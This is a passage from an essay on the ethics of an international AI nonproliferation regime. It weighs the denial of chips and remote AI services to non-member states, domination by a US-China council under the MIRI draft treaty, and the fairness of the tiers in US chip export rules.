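The seriousness of refusing to sell chips to people outside the agreement depends largely on whether they can still use chips elsewhere. A university that can rent the same computing power in a member state loses some money, privacy and independence when it can't buy the hardware, but seldom anything essential. A clinic with a poor internet connection, or a country whose law requires patients' records to stay in the country, would lose more.

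Another clause in the same article is harder to defend. Members would need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders even *non-AI* chips made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. That process is more than a decade old, so the category includes the main processors of practically every current phone and laptop. Scher and colleagues themselves say that AI chips are easy to tell apart from smartphone chips, for example by their large high-bandwidth memory. If so, there seems little reason for a ministry replacing its office computers to need permission from a body over which two foreign governments hold vetoes. The technical body might approve such sales routinely, but the draft contains no presumption that it will. Tracking unusually large orders would be a much milder way to catch a government trying to build AI hardware out of ordinary parts.

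### Refusing the use of models and cloud computing

The MIRI draft allows remote access by default. Outsiders could rent chips in member states, because the regime would already be monitoring those chips for forbidden training. But Scher and colleagues add that, "if need be", members could ban outsiders from renting chips and from using AI models over the internet.

The safety case for also banning remote access to supervised models is weak. An outsider who sends questions to an existing model in a supervised data centre isn't training anything and can't carry the chips away. Some users are dangerous, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, but a company can check who its customers are, refuse certain requests and close an abuser's account without shutting out a country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that when a technology can do both good and harm, developers may need to restrict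 the knowledge but can still share the benefit through tools and services. Remote access to a supervised model is a good example. A general ban on it would mostly serve to pressure governments that hadn't joined the regime, which makes it a sanction, with the problems that sanctions bring.

Remote access also makes outsiders dependent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which is about the European Union, argues that concentration is not in itself a human rights violation but does harm by, for example, making access unequal and making it harder to change providers or have a decision reviewed. A regime that refuses to sell chips and offers rented computing instead pushes outsiders towards this position, because they have fewer ways to run their own systems and no alternative if the service ends.

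### A health system that loses its AI

Consider a hypothetical country of 30 million people that has not joined the agreement. Its health ministry pays a foreign company whose models read 10,000 chest X-rays a day, mainly to find tuberculosis. The ministry now employs 100 radiologists, down from 300, because the software does most of the work. The company also runs the ministry's billing system and drafts its letters. The regime then orders the company to stop serving non-members.

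Losing the letter-writing software is a nuisance, but nobody has a right to it. The X-rays are different. If each remaining radiologist can read 60 a day, 6,000 get read and 4,000 do not, so the backlog reaches 120,000 after 30 days. If one in 200 shows active tuberculosis, about 600 people are untreated for a disease that can kill them, and they may be infecting their families while they wait.

These patients are worse off than if the company had never come, because then the ministry would still have its 300 radiologists. That is the main reason cutting off a service is worse than never offering one. A landowner who lets a village fill in its well because he is piping in water can't shut the pipe without notice and claim that he has only stopped being generous. The Committee similarly has a strong presumption against "retrogressive measures", which reduce people's enjoyment of the right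 to science. Such a measure must be necessary and proportionate, last no longer than it has to, and leave the core duties intact. The Committee wrote this mainly with a state's treatment of its own people in mind, so it does not settle the legal question for people abroad.

Losing the service can bring the regime below the floor by threatening the right to subsistence. That right comes into play once the backlog delays treatment that people need to survive and the ministry cannot put a substitute in place in time. Health is not on Buchanan and Keohane's short list, but Shue counted minimal preventive health care as part of subsistence, and untreated tuberculosis threatens life. Here both conditions are met within days. With 18 months' notice they might never be met, because the ministry could hire radiologists or run a freely available model on its own machines, which takes only a few chips.

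The MIRI draft could block that option too. Its presumption of denial has no minimum quantity, so it applies to a hospital's order for four chips as well as to an order for 40,000. Article VI has no exemption for medical use. The draft's medical exceptions cover training and research, and its duty to limit harm to essential services covers sabotage and attacks, and then only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The presumption is not a ban, so officials could still approve the hospital's order, but a patient's treatment would depend on how quickly they did.

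Much of the blame may lie with the country's own government, which has the first duty to its patients and was reckless to dismiss two thirds of its radiologists and keep no backup. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that when a state fails in this way, some philosophers hold that the duty passes to whoever is best able to help. The case against the regime doesn't need that principle, because the regime gave the order. If it learns of the backlog and restores the service within a week, it has made a bad mistake and corrected it. But if it knows about the 600 patients and still refuses because their government won't sign the agreement, it keeps depriving people of something they need to survive, and its conduct falls below the human-rights floor.

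Members' hospitals would be safer, but not completely safe. Under the draft, the technical body must have chips powered off when it can't rule out forbidden use, and the council might be able to disable them remotely. A hospital that had done nothing wrong could lose service because its software runs in the same building as a suspicious customer's.

### The comparison with peaceful nuclear energy

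The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* addressed a similar problem by giving states that renounced nuclear weapons something in return. Article IV, in the text provided by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. The parties also undertake to facilitate exchanges of equipment and knowledge for such purposes.

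The MIRI draft has no article giving members a right to the benefits of AI. Its preamble mentions preserving access to those benefits, but members' access depends on permission. Their chip purchases have a presumption of approval, while their purchases of chip-making equipment need the agreement of both the United States and China, and the council may cap the world's production of AI chips. A member that thought it was getting too little could object, but it could not claim a right to more.

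Article IV would help outsiders less than its wording suggests. The right belongs only to states that are party to the treaty, so a patient can't invoke it. Peaceful use must also conform with the promises not to spread or acquire weapons, and governments have disagreed for decades about when it does. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* reproduces a statement to a conference on the treaty in which the US called "spurious" certain states' complaints that others were wrongfully trying to halt their nuclear programmes. A right to peaceful AI would be harder still to apply, since the same chips can be used to read X-rays or to train a forbidden model. But a clinic's order would start with a presumption in its favour, and the regime would have to show why that purchase was dangerous.

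### Nobody has a right to endanger others

The best defense of the regime is that nobody has a right to a technology that endangers other people. A town may badly need electricity and still have no right to a reactor that is likely to melt down. The right to science supports this defense. The Committee endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against unacceptable harm, including harm that threatens human life or can't be reversed, without waiting for scientific certainty. Human extinction would meet any definition of unacceptable harm. The Committee also urges states to make multilateral agreements against dangerous technologies. But it adds that the public should know the risks and help decide which ones to accept, and a council of two governments would find that condition hard to meet.

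If MIRI's researchers are right about superintelligence, the reply succeeds against any claim to train frontier models, because the outsider's own citizens are among the people who would die. It succeeds only in part against a claim to own chips. Eight chips in a hospital endanger nobody, but a government might collect thousands under medical pretexts, which is a reason to count and inspect chips and to refuse large orders. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, eight chips would exceed the safe limit within a year, so the allowance might have to shrink. Even then, the danger would justify keeping chips out of the hospital but not denying it AI readings of its X-rays, which a supervised data centre in a member state could provide.

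The reply hardly works as a defense of denying remote services, because a supervised model that looks for tuberculosis endangers nobody. A defender of the regime could answer that any country outside it can end the denial by joining. That is often a good answer to governments, but patients can't sign a treaty, and in many countries they can't vote out the officials who refuse to.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* contains another version of the reply, based on energy use instead of catastrophe. Unrestricted use of AI could consume so much power, and do so much ecological harm, that it undermines the basic rights of future generations. If so, that is a reason to ration AI for everyone, including the rich countries that use most of it, but not a reason to exclude outsiders in particular.

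The argument from danger is similarly limited in an exclusive regime. If the fear is that anyone who builds superintelligence will lose control of it, members are as dangerous as outsiders and must stop too, as they would under the MIRI draft. Members that keep training frontier models must also argue that they can be trusted with the technology and the others cannot. This may be true of some governments and some terrorist groups, but it is a judgment about particular people, and those judged untrustworthy can reasonably ask for the evidence.

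## Does a club of frontier AI states dominate everyone else?

Suppose the regime restores the health ministry's X-ray service within a week, apologises, and never interrupts it again. The patients get their readings, and nobody's right to subsistence is in danger. But the ministry now knows that a council of two foreign governments can stop the service whenever both agree. The country's diplomats will probably hesitate to criticise either government at the United Nations. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that the country has lost some of its freedom, even though nobody is interfering with it.

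### The kindly master

Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles imposed by other people. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit asks what this implies about a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats him and lets him do as he likes, so by Berlin's measure the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. But the slave has to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep quiet about anything that might annoy him, because the master could change his mind at any time and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this domination and holds that nobody who lives under it is free.

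Interference can also occur without domination. A law against drunk driving interferes with drivers, but nobody dominates them if they share control of the law as equal citizens. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea of freedom to AI, explains that being left alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A ban on dangerous training runs need not dominate anyone if the people who live under it also control it, while a regime that could enforce whatever rules it liked could dominate people even if it never enforced any.

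### From slaves to states

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applied the idea to relations between countries. Ideally, every people would have a state that represents them without dominating them, and nobody abroad would dominate that state. A state can be dominated without being invaded. A small country that writes its laws to avoid annoying the neighbour that supplies its gas is in much the same position as the slave. Pettit hoped weaker states could protect themselves partly by banding together and partly through international bodies where governments have to defend their policies with reasons others can accept.

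Those bodies can also dominate the states they regulate. *Legitimate International Institutions*, a chapter by Pettit, starts from the point that international agencies can do this just as states can dominate their citizens, and asks what could protect states in the way that democratic control helps to protect citizens. Later, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) described a world that still has many separate states but where no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

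Pettit gives full protection only to states that represent their people. Dorothea Gädeke disagrees in *The domination of states*. She argues that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to set up a political order of their own, even if their present government is unrepresentative. She also denies that making individuals freer can justify dominating their state. On her view, domination is a continuing relationship, not a separate act that its benefits could outweigh. This matters for AI because many countries outside an agreement would probably be undemocratic. If members control a dictator's data centres, the people who overthrow him will still depend on those members.

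States may be dominated without having a single dominator. Cécile Laborde, in *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010), distinguishes domination by a particular agent from systemic domination, in which arrangements such as trade rules leave poor countries exposed to the power of others without anyone having planned it. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni later argued, in *What Is a Free State?* (2016), that globalisation can erode the freedom of formally independent states, and that these states need international institutions to protect it. Republican theorists therefore have reasons both to want an AI regime and to fear one.

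Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives a definition that is easier to apply. One party dominates another to the extent that the weaker party depends on the relationship, and the stronger party has more power in it and can use that power arbitrarily. The more the weaker party would lose by leaving, the more dependent it is. For Lovett, power is not arbitrary if it is constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. Pettit sets a stricter condition, that the people subject to the power control it.

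For an AI regime, these accounts lead to a test with three questions:

- Who holds the power to interfere, and with which interests?
- Can those subject to it contest its use before someone whom the holder does not control, with a real chance of stopping it?
- Can they leave at a cost they can bear?

The answers to these questions come in degrees, and a good answer to one can make up for bad answers to others. For example, a rude and capricious shopkeeper does not dominate customers who can go to the shop next door.

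### Two governments, two vetoes

Under the draft by MIRI's researchers, two governments hold nearly all the power over the other members:

| Power | Who uses it | What other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy and the budget; appoint or recall the head of the technical body | The United States and China, by consensus | Join the debate if the two invite them |
| Change computing thresholds at once in an emergency | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the two governments | Complain to the two governments |
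| Approve a supervised training run | An American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom can refuse | Complain to the two governments |
| Switch off chips remotely, if the technology exists | The two governments | Complain to the two governments |
| Judge complaints | The two governments | Supply information |
| Amend the agreement | The two governments | Recommend changes; attend a review conference every three years |

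The need for consensus protects some countries. The council cannot order an inspection, make a member give up hardware or switch off its chips unless both governments agree, so a close ally of either can hope for a veto in its favour. But that leaves the ally dependent on that government, and a country friendly with neither government has no such protection. When a member needs permission for a training run, either government can block it, and the draft does not require an inspector to give a reason for refusing.

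The two governments have the best protection. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs both governments' approval, so either can block an inspection of its own sites. Either can also block a finding that it broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues count on each power's intelligence services to catch the other cheating. That is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone else if the two cheat together. For example, if both governments agreed to apply the exemptions for supposedly safe training runs generously to their own laboratories, no other member could overrule them.

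This reliance on intelligence also makes accusations hard to contest. The technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it learns, unfiltered, while other members have no right to the same access. In a dispute, the council provides "appropriate information in its possession", and the two governments would decide what is appropriate. A member accused based on an American intercept might never see it, though any inspectors sent would need that member's approval.

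Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with significant power or with leverage over AI development, which are the states that need protection least. The founders would also have to agree on each newcomer, and they would have good reason to admit few because every council member has a veto. The council is supposed to emulate the International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, and the agency's full membership elects 22 of them.

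The emergency power over thresholds is easier to defend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. If this happened again, a limit that took a year to renegotiate would be useless. But if the limit suddenly dropped from 16 H100 chips to eight, a university that legally owned 12 would have to move them to a monitored facility. Independent judges could review an emergency rule after it takes effect, but under this draft only the council would.

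Remote switch-off most closely resembles the kindly master. Under Article VII, the technical body may adopt devices that let the council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", so the council's uncertainty would be enough. Nobody has yet made such devices secure, and Scher and colleagues think this could take two to five more years. They could sit in chips that a country's hospitals and banks depend on, and its government might become cautious even if nobody ever used the devices. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which they leave out of their draft. These would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would be much less like mastery, because each would have the same hold over the other. Under the draft, every country except those two could lose its chips without its consent.

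Signing the agreement would not make this power legitimate, because the founders could later change what the others had signed. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but their text requires the support of only two of them. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it. The draft fails Lovett's easier standard as well as Pettit's because, although its thresholds are public rules, the two governments they are supposed to constrain can rewrite them.

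A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either hand its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment over to control that the council approves or have them permanently disabled. Afterwards, members would normally refuse to sell it chips, and it would still face "protective actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military force, if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these exit terms go beyond any they could readily find in past treaties. A state that never joined would be in much the same position, except that it couldn't raise a dispute, which only members may do.

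There is good reason to make leaving the regime hard, because a country that could take its chips home and start training might endanger everybody. But the lack of independent review is more serious when members can't easily leave. Most people can't easily leave their own state either, which is a large part of why they need votes and courts. If a regime can't safely let members leave, it has to give them more say over what it does.

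### When exclusion compounds

Domination can be temporary, because a weak country may grow, find new allies and renegotiate. Entrenchment takes away its means of doing so, and exclusion from AI might cause entrenchment through ordinary compound growth. As an example with invented growth rates, if the club's members and the outsiders start with economies of equal size, and members grow by 5% a year with advanced AI while outsiders grow by 2% without it, the members' economy is a third larger after ten years and 2.4 times as large after thirty. Members can then spend 2.4 times as much on their armed forces for the same share of income, and outsiders have to negotiate over admission from a much weaker position than at the start.

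Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, which don't make factories more productive, whereas AI might make them much more productive. If AI systems also take over AI research, as Scher and colleagues fear, a leader's advantage could grow enormously within months or a few years, long before outsiders could respond.

Poorer countries' disadvantages in AI reinforce one another even without a ban. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a policy paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, describes countries that lack energy, computing power, data, skilled people and capital all at once. Donated machines are useless there without electricity and engineers. Universities without chips can't teach modern methods, and the best researchers leave for higher salaries. The jobs AI tends to automate first include the call-centre, transcription and junior software work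 through which some countries had hoped to grow richer. This fits Laborde's idea of systemic domination. Much of the gap would exist without an AI regime, so it would be unfair to blame the regime for all of it. It is very hard to say how much a ban would add.

A halt that applies to everyone would probably entrench its members' lead less than Belfield's proposal for a joint frontier project among the United States and its allies, because members would not be racing ahead. But the gap could still grow. AI chips last only a few years. Members could replace theirs and add a few more, while outsiders would normally be unable to buy any, so over a ban lasting decades an outsider's stock could shrink to almost nothing. The end of the ban could matter even more. The agreement has no end date, and only the council could change it. Whenever the council lifted the limits, members would have the data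 centres, the chip factories and the people to run them, while outsiders would have to start from the beginning.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could entrench power far more. They think that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They want the halt partly to gain time to design better institutions. A republican who accepts this forecast has a strong reason to support a halt. She could still reject the council, because stopping dangerous training runs does not require two governments to judge complaints against themselves.

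### Should the floor forbid domination?

The case for adding non-domination to the floor starts from the security of rights. If a patient's treatment continues only because foreign officials have not changed their minds, Shue would say she has it by luck and hardly has a right to it. Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning about police and courts leads toward the same conclusion. A council that can switch off a country's computers has a new power similar to that of police and courts, and it seems odd to wait for the first abuse before asking for safeguards.

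The main objection is that a general ban on domination would condemn most existing institutions. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has a veto that nobody can overrule. The NPT has divided countries into two classes for more than half a century. Buchanan and Keohane say that the World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, tests Pettit's assumptions with examples mostly from international economic law. Trade is a hard test because many countries are free to leave the system in theory but not in practice. If all these institutions fail a standard, it does little to help people tell a tolerable AI regime from an intolerable one.

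Buchanan and Keohane also think that weak states are safer with multilateral bodies than without them, because weak states are the majority there and strong states generally threaten them less inside such bodies than outside them. This is partly true of AI, since the United States already restricts chip exports under its own law without asking anyone abroad. But the argument relies on institutions restraining strong states, and two rivals that join forces may become less restrained than before. A country that can't get what it needs from American companies can now look to China, which, as Stauffacher notes, lets anyone use and adapt several of its leading models. A joint regime could take that option away, and weak states would have no majority in a council of two. Leaving aside the protection from catastrophe, some countries might well be freer with no agreement.

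Buchanan and Keohane admit that a floor of only basic rights does not address the complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate global institutions. They leave that complaint out of the floor because people disagree about what fairness requires, and even about what ought to be equal. This disagreement is a good reason not to put equal shares of AI's benefits in the floor, but a weaker reason to leave out domination, because people who disagree about fair shares can still agree that nobody should be the judge in their own case.

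They deal with domination elsewhere in their standard, by requiring an institution to publicly justify its more controversial policies, answer critics in good time, and be open to changing whom it answers to and for what. If non-domination were part of the floor, the MIRI council would have no right to rule from its first day, before it had hurt anyone, unless the exception for grim alternatives applied. With non-domination outside the floor, the council's structure would count heavily against it, but a large enough cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh that. Letting benefits compensate seems right for many structural faults, but wrong when the unchecked power extends to things that people need to survive.

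### Smaller demands

A narrower rule would forbid only uncontestable power over basic interests. Under it, two governments could decide how many operations a training run may use, which would be unfair to others but would not breach the floor. They could not have the power to shut off the chips behind a country's hospitals or water supply unless an independent body could stop them from using it. This restriction would usually reduce safety very little. If a hospital's software shared a building with a suspicious training run and inspectors had only hours to act, the independent review would have to take place soon after they acted.

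Others might forbid only permanent exclusion. A regime could keep states out for a time if they could get in by meeting published conditions and the ban lapsed unless members renewed it. This suits a floor that condemns injustices only when they persist, and it deals directly with entrenchment. The MIRI draft would pass on membership, because any state may join, but no state can earn a council seat by meeting conditions. The rule is also easy to get around, because members could extend a temporary arrangement indefinitely, as they did in 1995 with the NPT, which originally ran for 25 years. It would also let the council keep its hold over the hospitals in the meantime, so it works better as an addition to the rule on basic interests than as a substitute.

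Stauffacher would reduce the power that needs checking by limiting a binding treaty to extreme risks, and to systems that used roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and were far more capable than earlier ones. This follows the approach countries took to banking after the 2008 crisis, when they agreed on shared rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left the rest to national regulators. The same obligations would apply to any system with the same abilities, whoever built it. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule, so the leading AI powers would not set it alone. MIRI's researchers would object that this threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than theirs, and that a panel with a fixed schedule could miss a sudden advance. But the panel could also review a lower threshold, and it could meet early if necessary.

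Stauffacher also insists that access to AI be part of the bargain, because other countries will not accept a treaty that looks like "pulling up the ladder". The form of access matters, because a country that receives AI services the givers can withdraw is still under their power, even if they use it kindly. Nobody can easily take back an openly released model that the country runs on its own machines.

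This distinction is a problem for a coalition of democracies. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term hope. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group can't see what is happening in many of the places where the risks lie, and that people expected to follow rules should have some part in making them. Ryan says the essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to hand out.

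A club of democracies would have advantages over most other clubs, because a free press, courts and opposition parties make it more likely that someone will expose an abuse. But voters mostly hold their governments to account for what happens to voters, and electing a government does not make the people it dominates abroad any freer. Buchanan and Keohane warn that a standard requiring only democracies' consent could work against the world's poorest people, since democracies tend to be richer and more powerful.

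Ryan wants a body broader than any single coalition to certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them where necessary. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting its standards. He concedes that inspection is hard to agree on, and recalls that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early. The failed talks are also the best argument for a small club, since ten years would be too long if the danger is only a few years away. A club formed for that reason could fairly claim to be a stopgap if its founding treaty set a date on which the founders would lose control over admission and amendments.

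## When does sorting countries into tiers become wrongful discrimination?

The United States has twice drawn up lists of countries to decide who may freely buy AI chips, and each time some friendly countries faced restrictions. Both lists are part of US export law, but any AI nonproliferation regime with tiers would need something similar and would face the same complaints about where countries are placed.

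### The three tiers of January 2025

A week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. It set limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,840.

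| Tier | Places | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and Canada; the United Kingdom and Norway; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; Australia and New Zealand; and, within the European Union, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will meet certain conditions |
| Middle | Nearly everywhere else, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil | Up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s; up to double that if the government gave security assurances |
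| Bottom | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Applications normally refused |

Buyers in the middle tier had some ways around the cap. Each could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company that passed a security review could hold much more in each country, with a limit that rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau expected these limits to keep such a company's clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. Companies from the top tier could also build data centres in the middle tier, but could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country there. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but added no limits on using models over the internet.

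To place a country in the top tier, the Bureau required that its government had taken measures against diversion (the leaking of chips to forbidden users) and that local firms were likely to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies and partners. A few pages later, the Bureau described the second condition instead as an environment in which firms would use AI in economically beneficial ways. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

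The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Nvidia had spoken out against it, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from American partners and allies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status".

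### The five countries of November 2026

The new administration first relaxed its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau.

Ten months later they tightened the rules for other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries carry a high risk of diversion. Many other countries, mainly ones the United States already regarded as a concern, needed licences before. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if exporters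 file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (The Bureau writes "super intelligence" throughout, because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". It doesn't mean AI far beyond human ability.)

The same rule restricts renting computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to get a licence.

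That threshold equals about 758 H100s, some 47 times the 16 H100s above which the MIRI draft would put a cluster under monitoring. At full capacity, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, and the draft bans training runs that reach that total. So the American rule would let a Chinese company rent enough computing power for a training run that MIRI's researchers consider too dangerous for anyone. But it limits companies from some countries far more than their American rivals, while the MIRI draft would limit both equally.

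The November rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster points out that it left an important part in place. American controls still cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going, so a Malaysian company can't avoid the controls by ordering from Taiwan.

Singapore's government answered that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Gibson's *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (2026), which is based on an investment adviser's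 commentary, reports that Singapore had also begun talks about "trusted access" for local companies and that Brazil was watching developments closely.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called the matter "quite worrying" on 6 December, although he said the situation was under control for now. According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), he said tens of thousands of workers could be affected, and he was seeking a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. That position would also have to suit other members, including Indonesia and Thailand. These governments were bargaining with a supplier they can't easily replace, which is part of why domination is hard to resist.

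### What the law of equality covers

The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. This principle gives states the same legal standing, so a small state's consent to a treaty counts as much as a large one's, but it does not require a state to treat all others alike. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. A list of trusted buyers is therefore compatible with sovereign equality. An agreement between two governments that claimed to bind all the others would be much harder to reconcile with sovereign equality.

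Trade treaties are stricter. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) member that grants an advantage to goods bound for one country must grant it to like goods bound for every other member. Requiring a licence to export chips to Malaysia but not to Japan therefore looks like a breach. The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including wartime and other emergencies in international relations.

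In 2019 a WTO panel held that this wording does not make each government the sole judge of its own case. Russia had argued for nearly that much discretion after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan. The panel held that whether an emergency exists is an objective question. A government may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way of protecting them. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly were an emergency.

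The American tiers would probably pass this test if a panel accepted that tension with China amounts to an emergency, since requiring licences for chip exports to countries from which smugglers might send them to China is a plausible way to keep them out. But plausibility is a low standard that lets a government choose a clumsy or insulting measure when a better one exists. The test is also hard to enforce, because the United States maintains that panels can't review its security claims. When panels ruled in 2022 against steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had defended on security grounds, it appealed to a WTO appeals body that no longer had any judges.

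Human rights law protects people rather than states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and national origin, but the committee that monitors it accepts a difference in treatment if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. In 1989 the committee found that France had discriminated against Senegalese men who had served in its army by paying them lower pensions than their French comrades because of their nationality. The committee reasoned that the pensions were for military service, and the Senegalese had done the same service.

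Nationality has weaker protection than race. In 2021 the International Court of Justice held that the treaty against racial discrimination, which covers "national origin", does not cover a person's current nationality. Human-rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's territory or under its control, so a Malaysian engineer would have little chance of using them against the US Commerce Department.

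### Equal states and unequal people

Treating states equally can mean treating their people very unequally. The Diffusion Rule gave every middle-tier country, including India and Luxembourg, the same basic cap of about 50,000 H100s. That would have allowed India about 34 chips per million people and Luxembourg about 73,000, or roughly 2,000 times as many per person. Companies that passed the security review could have imported more, which might have narrowed the gap.

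Treating states unequally may also have little effect on their people. Under either rule, a student in Bangkok could use the same chatbots as one in Copenhagen, although Denmark was in a higher tier. So it makes sense to ask what a tier does to a country's people before asking whether it insults their government. An insult can still harm people, because investors may avoid a country that the United States calls risky. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) warned of damage to Southeast Asia's reputation.

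Rules based on a company's headquarters fall somewhere between the two. Companies don't have human rights in the way people do, but their employees and customers do. If a Chinese company in Singapore can't rent computing power, its Singaporean staff may lose their jobs because of who owns the company. Rules that exclude students and researchers by nationality treat individuals unequally much more directly, and need separate justification.

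### "Nuclear apartheid"

The best-known objection to tiers concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified with a test in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could never qualify. After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, asked in his essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised powers safer.

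The word "apartheid" overstates the case. South Africa's government sorted its own people by race and denied most of them a vote, while the treaty sorts states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and most states joined it. But Singh had found a real weakness, because a test date can't show whether a government is responsible, and the five recognised nuclear states had hardly earned their status by good behaviour. Defenders of the treaty reply that each additional nuclear state adds to the danger, so the line had to go somewhere, and the 1967 cutoff at least stopped the list from growing. This justifies having a line but doesn't show that the states inside it deserve their privilege, which is partly why the treaty also commits them to work towards disarmament.

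India had earlier made a more limited complaint. In 1967 its delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that other countries could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in peaceful uses of nuclear energy. For AI, barring countries from training frontier models resembles the inequality in weapons, but capping a country's chips also limits its hospitals, universities and companies.

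In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India had agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause on nuclear testing. It also had a good record of not exporting weapons technology. Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, got no such exemption. The difference in treatment reflected the two countries' conduct, but Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, and it is hard to tell how much each reason counted.

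### What would justify a tier

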